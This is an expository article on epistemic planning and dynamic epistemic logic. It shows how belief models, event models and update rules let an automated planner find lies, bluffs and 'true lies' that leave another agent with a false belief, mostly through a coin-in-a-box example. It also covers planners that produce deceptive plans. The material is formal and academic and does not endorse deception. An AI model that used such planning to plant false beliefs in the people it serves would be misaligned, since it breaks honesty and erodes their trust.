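# Planning to create false beliefs in other agents

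## What it takes to represent another agent's false belief

In automated planning, a branch of artificial intelligence, a program receives a description of a situation, a list of available actions and a goal, and searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. The goal is usually physical, such as getting a parcel to the right address. Epistemic planning also allows goals about what agents know or believe. In some of these problems, one agent, the deceiver, looks for statements or actions that will leave another agent, the target, believing something false. Before the search can begin, the program must be able to record the target's beliefs separately from the facts, because in a deception the two differ.

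A coin lies tails up in a closed box. Anna has looked inside. Ben saw her look but has not looked himself. Anna wants Ben to believe the coin lies heads up.

### Worlds and arrows

A proposition is a statement that is either true or false. The coin room example uses only one, h, which means "the coin lies heads up", so its negation, ¬h, means the coin lies tails up. A possible world is a way things might be, in which every proposition is true or false. With one proposition, there are initially two worlds: H, where h is true, and T, the actual world, where h is false.

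Arrows between worlds represent beliefs. An arrow for Ben from T to H means that in T, Ben considers H possible. An agent's arrows together make up that agent's accessibility relation. The coin room has the following arrows.

- Anna: from T to T, and from H to H.
- Ben: from T to both T and H, and from H to both T and H.

Anna's arrows never cross from one world to the other, because she has seen the coin and would have noticed if it were heads. Ben's arrows cross in both directions. The arrows that start in H are needed even though the coin is not heads up, because Ben does not know that, and what he believes about Anna depends on what she would believe in H. *The Epistemic Planning Domain Definition Language* (Burigana and Fabiano, 2026), the official guideline for the epistemic planning track of the 2026 International Planning Competition, makes the same point with three cameras pointed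 at stacked blocks. One camera sees every block, but the model still needs arrows for it in the worlds where it cannot see one of them, because the agents behind the other two cameras cannot rule those worlds out.

The worlds, the arrows and the mark on the actual world form an epistemic state, which logicians also call a pointed Kripke model, after the philosopher Saul Kripke. One rule then gives the meaning of the belief operator B:

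B_i φ ("agent i believes φ") is true in a world w exactly when φ is true in every world that i's arrows reach from w.

Three statements about the coin room show the rule at work, with a for Anna and b for Ben.

"Anna believes tails" is written B_a ¬h. This is true at T because Anna's only arrow from T leads back to T, where ¬h is true.

The formula for "Ben believes neither" is ¬B_b h ∧ ¬B_b ¬h. It is also true at T, because Ben's arrows from T reach both T, where heads is false, and H, where tails is false.

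"Ben believes that Anna knows which" is written B_b(B_a h ∨ B_a ¬h), and checking it means following Ben's arrows and then Anna's. From T, Ben's arrows lead to H and T. Anna's only arrow from H leads back to H, so she believes heads there. In T she believes tails. The statement is true at T because Anna believes one or the other in every world Ben considers possible, even though Ben doesn't know which.

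Under the rule, anyone who believes φ also believes every ψ that follows logically from φ, because ψ is true wherever φ is true. The model therefore assumes that Ben draws every conclusion that follows from his beliefs, immediately and without error, which no real person does. A deceiver who plans with this model will expect Ben to notice any inconsistency in her story, and will overlook the false beliefs he might form through bad reasoning alone.

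### Why a logic of knowledge is not enough

Suppose Anna has succeeded and Ben now believes heads. By the rule, all of Ben's arrows out of T must lead to worlds where h is true, and H is the only such world. So we keep his arrow from T to H and remove the one from T to itself. In general, an agent with a false belief has no arrow from the actual world to itself, because the belief is false there.

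We must also remove Ben's arrow from H to T. If it stayed, Ben would be undecided in H. Since H is now the only world he considers possible from T, in T he would believe heads and also believe that he was undecided. Without the two arrows, Ben has only one arrow from T to H and one from H to H, and Anna's arrows are unchanged. In this state the coin lies tails up and Ben believes heads, so ¬h ∧ B_b h is true. Ben also believes that Anna believes heads, because she does in H. Anna believes that Ben is mistaken, so B_a(¬h ∧ B_b h) is also true.

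Logicians who model knowledge do not allow such a state. They write K for "knows" and require every accessibility relation to be an equivalence relation, so every world has an arrow to itself. If Ben knows h in T, then h is true in every world his arrows reach from T, including T itself. Whatever an agent knows is therefore true. This is a sensible requirement for knowledge, but it makes ¬h ∧ K_b h a contradiction, so no sequence of actions could reach it as a goal.

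Belief needs weaker conditions than knowledge. *Subjective Knowledge and Reasoning about Agents in Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) gives the usual ones. Beliefs must be consistent but need not be true, and the relations must be serial, transitive and Euclidean. Serial means that at least one arrow leaves every world. Transitive means that if arrows lead from w to u and from u to v, another leads from w to v, so an agent who believes something also believes that she believes it. (Ben's leftover arrow from H to T broke transitivity.) Euclidean means that if arrows lead from w to both u and v, another leads from u to v, so an agent who lacks a belief believes that she lacks it. The logic with these three conditions is called KD45, and the logic of knowledge is called S5.

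The choice between equivalence relations and weaker conditions determines what a planner can represent. In *Epistemic planning for single- and multi-agent systems*, the paper that gave epistemic planning its name, Bolander and Andersen (2011) use equivalence relations for simplicity, but note that most of their work would also hold under weaker conditions. One of their examples comes from the Sally-Ann test, which psychologists use to find out whether a child has a theory of mind, the ability to represent what others believe and want. Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves the room, and Ann moves the marble to a box. A child who passes the test says that Sally will look in the basket, because Sally still believes the marble is there. In Bolander and Andersen's version, everyone is aware that Ann might move the marble once Sally has left. Sally therefore has arrows both to the world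 where the marble is in the basket and to the world where it is in the box, and the watching child concludes that Sally does not know where the marble is. The model represents Sally as ignorant of the marble's location and leaves out the false belief that is central to the psychological test.

*A Gentle Introduction to Epistemic Planning* (Bolander, 2017) gives an example of a false belief that equivalence relations cannot represent. A father telephones a clerk at one post office to ask about a parcel. A clerk at a second post office does not hear of the call or even consider that it might have happened, and so believes that no call took place. To model the second clerk, Bolander drops the requirement that the relations be equivalence relations.

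Other authors chose belief from the start. *Towards Empathetic Planning* (2019) adopts the belief operator expressly to model false beliefs, and *Modelling Multi-Agent Epistemic Planning in ASP* (2020) describes a planner whose states obey KD45. But the terms a paper uses don't reliably show whether its planning system can represent a deceived agent. That depends on whether the system allows an agent's arrows to leave out the actual world. Briglia, Fabiano and Mariani (2025), in *Scaling Multi-Agent Epistemic Planning through GNN-Derived Heuristics*, use "knowledge" and "belief" interchangeably, and Burigana and Fabiano have one operator that can stand for either and put no conditions on its arrows.

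### From the classical to the epistemic planning task

A classical planning task consists of an initial state, a finite set of actions and a goal formula. A state is a list of the propositions that are true. Each action has a precondition, which must be true before anyone can perform the action, and effects, which make some propositions true and others false. A solution is a finite sequence of actions that ends with the goal being true, where each action's precondition is true just before that action is performed. Bolander uses the example of a father whose present for his daughter is waiting at the post office. The goal is for him to be at home with the wrapped present. He can achieve it by going to the post office, picking up the present, going home and then wrapping it.

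To make the present a surprise, Bolander adds one more condition to the goal, ¬K_Daughter Has(Father, Present), meaning that the daughter does not know that her father has the present. The old plan now fails if the daughter is at home, because she will see him wrap the present there. In that case, the only plan that still works is to wrap it at the post office. No list of physical facts can express the new condition, so the state has to include what the daughter knows.

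The epistemic planning task makes this change throughout. The initial state is an epistemic state, and the goal formula may contain belief operators. Each action is an event model, which describes an event and what each agent takes it to be. An operation called product update combines the event model with the current epistemic state to give the next one. A solution is still a finite sequence of actions, each applicable when its turn comes, after which the goal formula is true.

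The father's extra condition asks for a secret, and his daughter's ignorance is enough to satisfy it. Anna's goal asks for more:

> ¬h ∧ B_b h

The goal must include both that the coin lies tails up and that Ben believes it lies heads up. If the goal were only B_b h (Ben believes heads), and Anna were able to turn the coin over, she could open the box, turn the coin to heads and show it to Ben, whose belief would then be true.

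Even the full formula allows an unwanted solution in systems that do not require serial relations. Thielscher and Son (2026), in *A Study of Belief Revision Postulates in Multi-Agent Systems (Extended Version)*, point out that an agent with no arrows out of the actual world has inconsistent beliefs. Such an agent considers no worlds possible, so every statement is trivially true in all the worlds it considers possible. A plan that left Ben in this condition would make both B_b h and B_b ¬h true, and he would believe heads only in the sense that he believed everything. A designer can exclude such plans by requiring serial relations or by adding ¬B_b ¬h to the goal.

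So far the evaluation has assumed an outside observer who knows that T is the actual world, but Anna has to plan from what she herself considers possible. Burigana and Fabiano represent this with a "local state", which marks every world that the planning agent considers possible instead of a single actual world. A goal counts as reached only if it is true in all the marked worlds. Anna has looked, so only T is marked and the two perspectives agree. If she had not looked, both worlds would be marked, and she could not count on the word "heads" to mislead Ben, because it might be true.

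A planner can work out that an agent needs to look at a coin before lying about it. *Planning in Multi-Agent Domains with Untruthful Announcements* (Pham, Son and Pontelli, 2023) gives a version of the coin room in which nobody has looked yet. Three agents stand around a locked box containing the coin, and only agent A has the key. A wants to learn which face is showing and make B and C believe the opposite. In the five-step plan, A signals B to look towards the box, signals C to do the same, opens the box, peeks inside, and announces the wrong face. The peek doesn't change the coin or what B and C believe about it, but A needs it to know which announcement would be false.

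A local state can also be wrong. If Anna misread the coin and it is really heads up, then the only world she considers possible is T, which is not the actual world. When she says "heads" and Ben believes her, she thinks the plan has worked, but she has given him a true belief.

### Beliefs about beliefs

The order of theory of mind is the number of nested beliefs an agent can represent. Anna needs first-order theory of mind to represent B_b h, Ben's belief about the coin. She needs second-order theory of mind for B_b B_a h, Ben's belief about what Anna believes, and third-order for B_b B_a B_b h, and the orders continue without limit. *EnactToM* (2026), a benchmark for embodied agents, includes a task with a second-order goal, in which the first agent must come to know that the second agent knows that a bowl is on a table. The benchmark's compiler translates this goal for a classical planner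 by creating one layer of "knows" facts about the bowl and a second layer for what the first agent knows about the second agent's knowledge. An epistemic state needs no separate layers because it uses the same arrows for every order, and each additional "believes that" means following one more arrow.

A planner also cannot derive higher-order beliefs, which are beliefs about other agents' beliefs, from first-order beliefs about the facts. Thielscher and Son show two epistemic states in which two agents have the same beliefs about the facts but different beliefs about each other. A planner that recorded only what each agent believes about the coin could not distinguish such states.

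This matters as soon as Anna wants to deceive Ben about herself. Suppose she would like him to believe, wrongly, that she has not looked into the box. The coin room has no proposition for "Anna has looked", but someone who has not looked believes neither heads nor tails, so the goal becomes:

> B_a ¬h ∧ B_b(¬B_a h ∧ ¬B_a ¬h)

Anna believes tails, and Ben believes that she has no belief either way. (With a separate proposition for "Anna has looked", Ben's mistake about the looking itself would be an ordinary first-order false belief. His mistake about her state of mind would still be second-order.)

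The model now needs three worlds instead of two. Ben has not seen the coin, so he should consider both heads and tails possible, and in each case he should take Anna to be undecided. This requires a tails world in which Anna has arrows to both a heads world and a tails world. This world must be separate from the actual one, where she has an arrow to tails only. Let T be the actual world, as before, and let T′ and H′ be a tails world and a heads world in which Anna has not looked.

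- Anna: from T to T only, and from each of T′ and H′ to both T′ and H′.
- Ben: from each of the three worlds to both T′ and H′.

In T, Anna believes tails. Ben's arrows lead to T′ and H′, where she is undecided, so the second half of the goal is also true. Again, none of Ben's arrows reach the actual world, although this time he has no false belief about the coin.

T and T′ agree on every proposition and differ only in their arrows. Such repetition makes epistemic states large. There are only 2ⁿ ways to make n propositions true or false, but, as Briglia and colleagues note, the same assignment can occur many times in one epistemic state, and the states can grow without limit as plans get longer.

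Anna's two goals are hard to achieve together, because if Ben believes that she has not looked, he has little reason to believe her when she says the coin is heads. A deceiver who plans to rely on her own testimony needs the target to believe that she knows the truth. This is a second-order belief, and Ben already holds it in the coin room as first described.

### Where the subject comes from

The logic is older than its use in planning. Jaakko Hintikka's book *Knowledge and Belief* (1962) founded the modern study of both notions in terms of possible worlds, but it dealt with what agents know or believe at a given moment. Jan Plaza added change in 1989 with a logic of public announcements. Jelle Gerbrandy and Willem Groeneveld treated private announcements in 1997, and in 1998 Alexandru Baltag, Lawrence Moss and Sławomir Solecki published the general system of event models from which most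 later work descends. This family of logics is commonly called dynamic epistemic logic, or DEL. Researchers mainly used it to study what follows once a given event has happened. In 2011 Bolander and Andersen asked instead which events an agent should bring about to reach a given epistemic state. In 2026 Thielscher and Son described DEL as a "quasi standard" for such problems, but added that there is still no established theory of how an epistemic state should change when an agent discovers that one of its beliefs was false. In 2023 Pham and colleagues presented an epistemic planner that could produce plans containing lies, and they knew of no earlier one that could.

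## How a lie changes what the hearer believes

Ben holds the false belief once all his arrows lead to H, the world where the coin is heads up. We can draw that state by deleting arrows by hand, but a planner needs a rule that takes any epistemic state and a description of what happened, and returns the next state. Dynamic epistemic logic has such a rule, and two works extended it to lies. *On the Logic of Lying* (van Ditmarsch, van Eijck and colleagues, 2012) treats the liar as someone outside the situation. *The Ditmarsch Tale of Wonders* (van Ditmarsch, 2011), later revised as *Dynamics of lying* (2014), adds liars who are agents in the situation.

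### Event models and product update

An event model looks like an epistemic state with events in place of worlds. It has four parts:

- a set of events, one for each thing that may be happening;
- a precondition for each event, which is a formula that must be true in a world for the event to happen there;
- arrows for each agent, where an arrow from event e to event f means that when e happens, the agent considers it possible that f is happening;
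- a mark on the event that actually happens.

Product update combines an event model with an epistemic state as follows.

- The new worlds are all the pairs (w, e) where the precondition of event e is true in world w.
- An agent has an arrow from (w, e) to (v, f) exactly when the agent had an arrow from w to v and also has one from e to f.
- The propositions true in (w, e) are those that were true in w.
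- The new actual world is the old actual world paired with the actual event.

Some event models also represent changes to facts, such as someone turning the coin over. A lie about the coin doesn't change which side is up, so event models without factual change are enough here.

The first example leaves out Anna, so Ben is the only agent. He considers both T and H possible, and a voice from outside the room says "heads". The coin is tails up, so the voice is lying. The event model has two events, "truth" with precondition h and "lie" with precondition ¬h. The actual event is "lie", but Ben believes every announcement is true, so his arrows from both events lead to "truth".

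Only two of the four possible pairs, (T, lie) and (H, truth), satisfy the preconditions. Ben has an arrow from (T, lie) to (H, truth), because he had one from T to H and has one from "lie" to "truth". He also has an arrow from (H, truth) to itself. He has no arrow to (T, lie), because he has none to the event "lie". So Ben now believes the coin is heads up, although it is still tails up.

The lie needs a separate event, even though Ben never considers that event possible. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues first try a model in which the precondition of the actual event is what the liar says. In Ben's case that precondition would be h, which is false in the actual world, T. T could then not be paired with the actual event, so the new state would have no actual world.

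A shortcut gives the same result as the two-event model. It keeps all the worlds and deletes every arrow that leads to a world where the announced statement is false. Gerbrandy and Groeneveld introduced this rule in 1997. Plaza's earlier logic deletes those worlds themselves, which works only for true announcements, since a false one would delete the actual world. Deleting worlds also cannot produce a false belief where there was none, because if every world had an arrow to itself beforehand, every remaining world still has one.

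Van Ditmarsch and colleagues sum up the effect of a lie in one equivalence. Write [!φ]ψ for "after a true announcement of φ, ψ is true", and [¡φ]ψ for the same after a lying announcement. Then:

> [¡φ] B_b ψ ↔ (¬φ → B_b [!φ] ψ)

If φ is false, Ben believes ψ after the lie exactly when he already believed that a true announcement of φ would make ψ true, so he reacts to the lie as he would to the truth. Similar equivalences cover the other connectives, and applying them repeatedly turns any formula about the situation after a lie into one about the situation before it. A deceiver can therefore, in principle, predict a lie's effects from the hearer's current beliefs.

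### Truthful, lying and bluffing announcements

An outside voice has no beliefs in the model. All that matters is whether its statement is true, so there are two cases. For a speaker with beliefs there are three, because she may believe p, believe ¬p, or believe neither. Van Ditmarsch attaches one kind of announcement to each:

| Announcement of p by Anna | Precondition |
|---|---|
| truthful | B_a p |
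| lying | B_a ¬p |
| bluffing | ¬B_a p ∧ ¬B_a ¬p |

None of the preconditions concerns whether p is true. If Anna misread the coin and says "tails" when it is heads, her announcement is truthful but false, and van Ditmarsch calls it a mistake. If she misread it and says "heads" to fool Ben, she is lying even though what she says is true. This agrees with Augustine, who judged liars by what they have in mind and not by the facts in his treatise on lying from about AD 395. Augustine also required a desire to deceive, which the three preconditions leave out.

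Van Ditmarsch distinguishes lying, which is saying what one believes to be false, from bluffing, which is saying something one has no belief about, because people commonly think lying is worse, or at least different. The distinction is partly a matter of choice. Bluffing could also be defined as saying anything one does not believe, which would make every lie a bluff.

Many software agents cannot express the second and third rows of the table. FIPA-ACL, a standard language for messages between agents, allows an agent to send an "inform" message only if it believes the content, so every well-formed assertion is sincere by definition. *Formalizing the Moral Evaluation of Speech Acts* (2026) points out that modeling lies requires relaxing this condition, and that outsiders could not check it because it concerns the sender's private state.

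### When the liar is in the room

Anna now returns to the model, and the coin room is as it was at the start. She says "heads".

When Anna is an agent inside the model, logicians standardly treat "Anna truthfully says heads" as "an outside voice truthfully announces that Anna believes heads". This would work if the coin really lay heads up. The rule would delete all arrows to T, where Anna does not believe heads, leaving Ben with only arrows to H. Anna would keep her arrow from H to H.

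The same translation fails for a lie. In T, an outside voice that announces "Anna believes heads" does say something false. But the rule deletes everyone's arrows to T, including Anna's arrow from T to itself, which was the only one she had there. Since she now considers no world possible, she believes every statement. Her beliefs are therefore inconsistent, because she believes her own lie, "heads", and still believes tails. *The Dynamic Turn in Paraconsistency* (Ongaratto and van Ditmarsch, 2026) applies to lies and mistakes a logic in which a contradiction does not entail everything, so an agent can have conflicting beliefs without believing every statement. That would reduce the error, but it would still misdescribe Anna, who has no conflicting evidence about the coin.

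Van Ditmarsch's repair is to treat speaker and hearer differently:

- The speaker's arrows stay as they are.
- The hearer keeps only the arrows that lead to worlds where the speaker believes the statement.

With R_a and R_b for the two sets of arrows before Anna announces φ, and R′_a and R′_b for the sets afterwards, the rule reads:

> R′_a = R_a
>
> R′_b = the arrows in R_b that lead to worlds where B_a φ is true

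The same rule covers truthful statements, lies and bluffs. They differ only in which precondition is true in the actual world. A lie works because all three look like truthful statements to Ben.

In the coin room, H is the only world where Anna believes heads. The lie therefore affects the six arrows as follows.

| Arrow | After Anna says "heads" | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Anna, T to T | stays | she is the speaker |
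| Anna, H to H | stays | she is the speaker |
| Ben, T to T | goes | in T, Anna believes tails |
| Ben, T to H | stays | in H, Anna believes heads |
| Ben, H to T | goes | in T, Anna believes tails |
| Ben, H to H | stays | in H, Anna believes heads |

The remaining arrows make Anna's goal, ¬h ∧ B_b h, true. Anna still believes the coin shows tails, while Ben believes it shows heads and that Anna believes this too. He also believes that Anna believes that he believes it, and so on without end, so he thinks heads is common belief between them.

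An event model for the same announcement has three events, one for each precondition in the table of announcements. Ben's arrows from all three lead to the truthful event, while Anna's run between all three in every direction. Despite these arrows, Anna can tell whether she is lying, because the preconditions are about her own beliefs. From T she considers only T possible, and only the lying event can happen there, so after the update she is certain that she lied.

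### What the hearer comes to believe

The rule deletes Ben's arrows to worlds where Anna does not believe heads, whether the coin lies heads or tails up. For a statement about plain facts, the lie therefore guarantees only that Ben comes to believe that Anna believes heads (B_b B_a h). In the coin room he also comes to believe heads himself, but only because he was already certain that Anna knew which way the coin lay.

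Suppose instead that the light is poor, and Ben thinks Anna may have misread the coin. His model then has a third world, M, in which the coin is tails up and Anna believes heads. Her arrow from M leads to H. Ben starts with arrows from every world to all three. When Anna says "heads", he drops his arrows to T but keeps those to H and M, since she believes heads in both. The same lie now convinces Ben that Anna sincerely believes heads but leaves him undecided about the coin, so she does not reach her goal.

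In general, when p is a plain fact, the hearer believes p after the announcement exactly when this was true before it:

> B_b(B_a p → p)

In words, Ben must already believe that if Anna believes p, then p is true. This formula can hold even if Ben is unsure whether Anna has any opinion. Suppose he considers T and H possible, and also T′ and H′, the worlds in which she has not looked. She believes heads only in H, so when he hears "heads" he keeps only his arrows to H. He concludes that the coin lies heads up and that she has looked. Van Ditmarsch uses a model with this structure to compare the three kinds of announcement. Anna would be lying in T, truthful in H, and bluffing in T′ or H′, but Ben would end up with the same beliefs each time. In H′, his belief about the coin would be true, but his belief that Anna had looked would be false.

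If Ben were certain that she had not looked, he would have arrows only to T′ and H′, and hearing "heads" would delete them all, because he would have to believe both that she was sincere and that she had no opinion. The model needs other rules for hearers whose beliefs already rule out the statement or the speaker's sincerity.

The rules so far also assume that Ben never suspects that Anna might be lying, which is wrong in games that allow lying. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues study one such game, a simplified version of Liar's Dice played with a coin. Two players stake one euro each. The first player tosses the coin, looks at it in secret and says "heads" or "tails". If she says "tails", she loses her euro at once. If she says "heads", she adds a euro to the stake, and her opponent must either give up or add a euro and challenge. After a challenge, the first player wins if the coin shows heads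 and loses if it shows tails.

In the equilibrium of this game, the first player always says "heads" when the coin shows heads, and also says it one time in three when the coin shows tails. The opponent challenges two times out of three. The first player then wins an average of a third of a euro per round. In the logical model of the game, the opponent's arrows allow for both a lie and the truth, so hearing "heads" changes nothing in what the opponent believes about the coin. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues concede that this is too crude. In six tosses, the first player will on average say "heads" three times when the coin shows heads and once when it shows tails. An opponent who knows the strategy and hears "heads" should therefore raise the probability of heads from one in two to three in four. Arrows alone cannot express this change, because they don't show how likely each world is. Van Ditmarsch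 and colleagues suggest adding probabilities to the events.

Even a hearer who is certain that a statement is false may not know whether it is a lie or a mistake. Suppose Anna says that a coin landed heads, and Ben believes it landed tails. He will think she is mistaken if he believes that she thinks it landed heads, and lying if he believes that she thinks it landed tails. But he can be wrong about her beliefs as well as about the coin, so his conclusion is also a belief that may be false.

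### Lies about beliefs

The statement can be about something other than the coin, including somebody's beliefs, because the rule depends only on the worlds in which the speaker believes what she says. Van Ditmarsch gives an everyday example. You know that a colleague is getting divorced, and you are certain that the person you are talking to knows it too, but neither of you has mentioned it. You begin tactfully with "You may not know that she is getting divorced". By the definition, this is a lie about the hearer's beliefs, though hardly anyone would hold it against you.

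Statements about the speaker's own beliefs are hard to classify as lies or bluffs. Suppose Anna has not looked at the coin. If she says "heads", she is bluffing. If she says "I believe it's heads", she is lying, because she knows she has no such belief. Yet Ben deletes the same arrows in both cases. Van Ditmarsch proposes removing the speaker's outer "I believe that" from each statement before classifying it. Both of Anna's sentences then count as bluffs.

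A hearer cannot believe some statements about their own beliefs. For example, Anna, who knows the coin is tails up, tells Ben, "It's heads, and you don't believe it's heads." In symbols, this is h ∧ ¬B_b h. Logicians call it a Moore sentence, after the philosopher G. E. Moore, who discussed how odd it is to say "I went to the pictures last Tuesday, but I don't believe that I did".

Anna would believe this sentence in H, where the coin lies heads up and Ben is undecided, but she does not believe it in T. Ben therefore keeps his arrows to H and drops those to T, as he did when she said "heads". He ends up believing the first half of the sentence, that the coin lies heads up, which makes the second half, that he does not believe this, false. He cannot believe the whole sentence, because he would then believe heads and also believe that he does not believe heads. An agent who believes something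 also believes that he believes it, so his beliefs would contradict each other.

Van Ditmarsch counts a lie like this as successful if Ben comes to believe heads, even if he does not believe the whole sentence. The guarantee about the speaker must also change tense. After "heads", Ben believes that Anna believes what she said. After the Moore sentence, he believes that she believed it when she spoke but no longer does, since in H she too can see that he now believes heads. A planner that defines success as "the hearer believes the sentence" would reject the Moore sentence, although it achieves everything that the plain lie "heads" achieves.

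The Moore sentence is also odd when it is true. Suppose the coin lies heads up, Ben is undecided, and a voice he trusts says the Moore sentence to him. The sentence is true when spoken but false once Ben accepts it. Logicians call such sentences self-refuting. *The Sources of Unknowability and Self-refutation in Epistemic and Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (2026) connects the two oddities in general by relating sentences that an agent can never believe or know to announcements that always change the hearer's arrows or eventually make themselves false.

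### Lies that come true

If a true announcement can make itself false, a false one might make itself true. Ågotnes, van Ditmarsch and Wang (2018), in *True Lies*, studied statements of this kind. They return to the outside voice, for which lying means saying something false, and write [φ]ψ for "after the announcement of φ, ψ is true". A statement φ is a true lie if the following holds in every epistemic state:

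> ¬φ → [φ]φ

A true lie is a statement φ that becomes true whenever it is announced while false. A statement about plain facts cannot do this, because announcing it does not change those facts. For example, saying that a coin shows heads does not turn it over. A true lie must therefore be at least partly about what the hearer believes.

In the coin room, their main example becomes "Either the coin lies heads up, or Ben believes that it does", written h ∨ B_b h. At the start, the statement is true at H, where the coin lies heads up, and false at T, where the coin lies tails up and Ben is undecided. When a trusted voice announces the statement to Ben, he keeps his arrows to H and drops those to T, so he comes to believe heads. This makes the second half true at T, so the whole statement is now true there.

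The same reasoning applies in any state where the statement is false and Ben is aware of what he does and does not believe. Since he does not believe that the coin lies heads up, he is certain that the second half is false. He can accept the statement only by accepting its first half, so he concludes that the coin does lie heads up.

If Anna tells this lie herself, the arrows are the same. She considers only T possible, where Ben now believes heads, so she has come to believe the sentence she lied with. This time her beliefs are correct, because the sentence is now true. Ben is just as wrong about the coin as he was after the plain lie. Whether Anna has deceived him depends on whether ¬h ∧ B_b h holds, not on whether her words are true afterwards.

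Some true lies are useless to a deceiver. "Ben believes the coin lies heads up" is false at the start, and Ben is certain that it is false. If he accepts it anyway, he loses all his arrows and believes everything, so the statement comes true, but so does every other statement of the form "Ben believes X". Ågotnes and colleagues therefore single out *believable* true lies, which the hearer considers possibly true beforehand. "Heads, or Ben believes heads" is one of these.

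They also asked what happens when the voice repeats the statement. Repeating h ∨ B_b h changes nothing because all of Ben's arrows already lead to H, so the statement stays true however often he hears it. Some statements are certain to follow a particular pattern of true and false as they are repeated, and Ågotnes and colleagues conjectured a complete list of these patterns. Yamada (2026) disproved the conjecture in *Classification of σ-validity in iterated announcements* and gave a corrected list.

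Yamada's list shows that if a statement always stays true when someone announces it truthfully once, it stays true through any number of repetitions. This doesn't hold for true lies, which are false statements that become true when someone announces them. For every number k, there is a true lie that is certain to stay true through k announcements but can become false at the next. A deceiver who relies on such a lie could make it false again by repeating it too many times.

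### The consecutive numbers riddle

In the next example, Bill tells a lie that becomes true through a longer series of steps. Van Ditmarsch takes the setting from a riddle that dates back to 1953. Anne and Bill each hear a whispered natural number (0, 1, 2 and so on). Both know that the numbers differ by one. Anne hears 2 and Bill hears 3.

Write (2,3) for the world where Anne has 2 and Bill has 3. Anne considers (2,1) and (2,3) possible, and Bill considers (2,3) and (4,3) possible. These worlds belong to a chain in which each neighbouring pair looks the same to one of the two:

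> (0,1) — Bill — (2,1) — Anne — (2,3) — Bill — (4,3) — Anne — (4,5) — …

In the original riddle both tell the truth, and four statements are enough for each to find out the other's number.

1. Anne says "I do not know your number." With 0 she would have known that Bill had 1, so this rules out (0,1).
2. Bill says "I do not know your number." With 1 he would now have known that Anne had 2, so this rules out (2,1). Anne is left with (2,3) and knows that Bill has 3.
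3. Anne says "I know your number." With 4 she would still have been unsure, so this rules out (4,3), and Bill knows that she has 2.
4. Bill says "I know your number", which tells Anne nothing new.

Now suppose Anne starts by lying, "I know your number." That could be true only if she had 0. Bill has 3 and is certain that she has 2 or 4, so he knows at once that she is lying. Anne could not have foreseen this because, for all she knew, Bill had 1, in which case he would have believed her and wrongly concluded that she had 0.

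The more interesting conversation starts with Anne's true statement and continues with a lie by Bill.

| Statement | Kind | Anne then thinks Bill has | Bill then thinks Anne has |
|---|---|---|---|
| (before anyone speaks) | | 1 or 3 | 2 or 4 |
| Anne: "I do not know your number." | truthful | 1 or 3 | 2 or 4 |
| Bill: "I know your number." | lie | 1 | 2 or 4 |
| Anne: "I know your number." | honest mistake | 1 | 2 |

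Anne's first statement doesn't change what either agent believes about the other's number, but it means that if Bill had 1, he would now know that she had 2. So when he says "I know your number", Anne keeps her arrow to (2,1), where he would be telling the truth, and drops her arrow to (2,3), the actual world. She now believes that he has 1, so when she replies that she knows his number, she is sincere but wrong.

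Bill can use her mistake to work out her number. If Anne had 4, she would have known that he had 3 or 5. He could not have known her number with either, so she would have caught the lie. From her confident reply, he can infer that she did not catch it and therefore has 2. "I know your number" was false when Bill said it, but Anne's answer has made it true. She still has a false belief about his number.

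(The step from her reply to 2 depends on what "know" means. Had Anne had 4, the lie would have deleted all her arrows, and by the bare rule for belief she would then believe every number to be Bill's, and so "know" it. Van Ditmarsch's calculation goes through only if her claim to know counts as a claim to hold a consistent belief.)

In the coin room, Anna already had all the information she needed and lied only to change what Ben believed. Bill lies to find something out. He works out what Anne would say if she believed him and what she would say if she did not, and because the two replies differ, he can get his answer from her reply. He also takes a risk that Anna did not, because when he speaks he still thinks Anne might have 4, in which case she would know immediately that he was lying.

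## What happens when the lie contradicts the hearer's beliefs

Anna's lie worked because Ben had no opinion about the coin. Suppose instead that both have looked into the box, and each saw the other look. Ben's only arrow from T, the actual world, now leads back to T. He believes the coin shows tails, and he believes that Anna believes this too. Anna still tells him it shows heads.

The rule for announcements lets Ben keep only the arrows that lead to worlds where Anna believes heads. His one arrow leads to T, where she believes tails, so the rule removes it and leaves him with none. He therefore believes everything, including that the coin lies heads up, that it lies tails up, that Anna is honest and that she is a liar. As van Ditmarsch notes, Ben's beliefs are inconsistent but the logic is still consistent. But B_b h is now true, so a planner that checks for it will recommend the lie.

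An honest report can cause the same problem. *Belief Contraction in Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (Belardinelli and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who believes she locked her office door. Bob, whom she trusts, tells her it was open. All her arrows lead to the world where the door is locked, and the update removes that world. With no arrows left, she believes everything, when she should have changed her mind about the door.

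### Why updates do not preserve consistent belief

Seriality, the condition that every world has at least one arrow out of it, keeps beliefs consistent. An announcement can break it, because the update only deletes arrows and can delete the last one out of a world. The other two conditions of KD45, transitivity and the Euclidean property, still hold after an announcement. They require a third arrow only where two others exist, and the update never deletes the third while leaving the other two.

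Ongaratto and van Ditmarsch give a counterexample with two worlds. A proposition p is true in the first and false in the second, and the agent's arrows from both worlds lead to the second. A true announcement of p removes the second world, which leaves the first with no arrow out of it.

This is Ben's situation after a successful lie, with T as the first world, H as the second and "the coin lies tails up" as p. If someone he trusts tells him the truth, he loses all his arrows. The logic of knowledge avoids this problem only because it rules out false beliefs. A planner that can represent false beliefs therefore needs a rule for what happens when the target hears the truth.

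### Credulous and skeptical hearers

A credulous hearer always applies the announcement rule. He is easy to deceive unless he already believes something that contradicts the lie. In that case lying to him is useless, because no particular false belief can guide what he does.

In the three-valued logic of Ongaratto and van Ditmarsch, a contradiction need not spread to the hearer's other beliefs. In their example, Cath tells Anne that she holds the clubs card, then denies it. Anne's model includes a world where "Cath holds clubs" counts as both true and false, and only that world remains after both announcements. Anne now believes the contradiction about the card but nothing absurd about other matters. A deceiver who leaves Ben with a similar contradiction about heads and tails still fails if her goal includes ¬B_b ¬h, meaning that Ben must not also believe tails.

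A skeptical hearer rejects any claim that contradicts his beliefs. The logicians David Steiner, and later Barteld Kooi and Bryan Renne, studied such updates, and van Ditmarsch applies them to lies. Ben accepts φ only if he already considered φ possible (¬B_b ¬φ). Otherwise his arrows stay the same. In the coin room, Ben has seen tails and does not consider heads possible, so he ignores Anna's claim of "heads" and her plan fails.

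That test is not enough for an undecided Ben who is certain that Anna has not looked. He considers heads possible, so her statement passes the test and he loses all his arrows. To prevent this, the rule needs a second test, ¬B_b ¬B_a φ, which holds when Ben considers it possible that Anna believes φ. With both tests, he ignores her statement.

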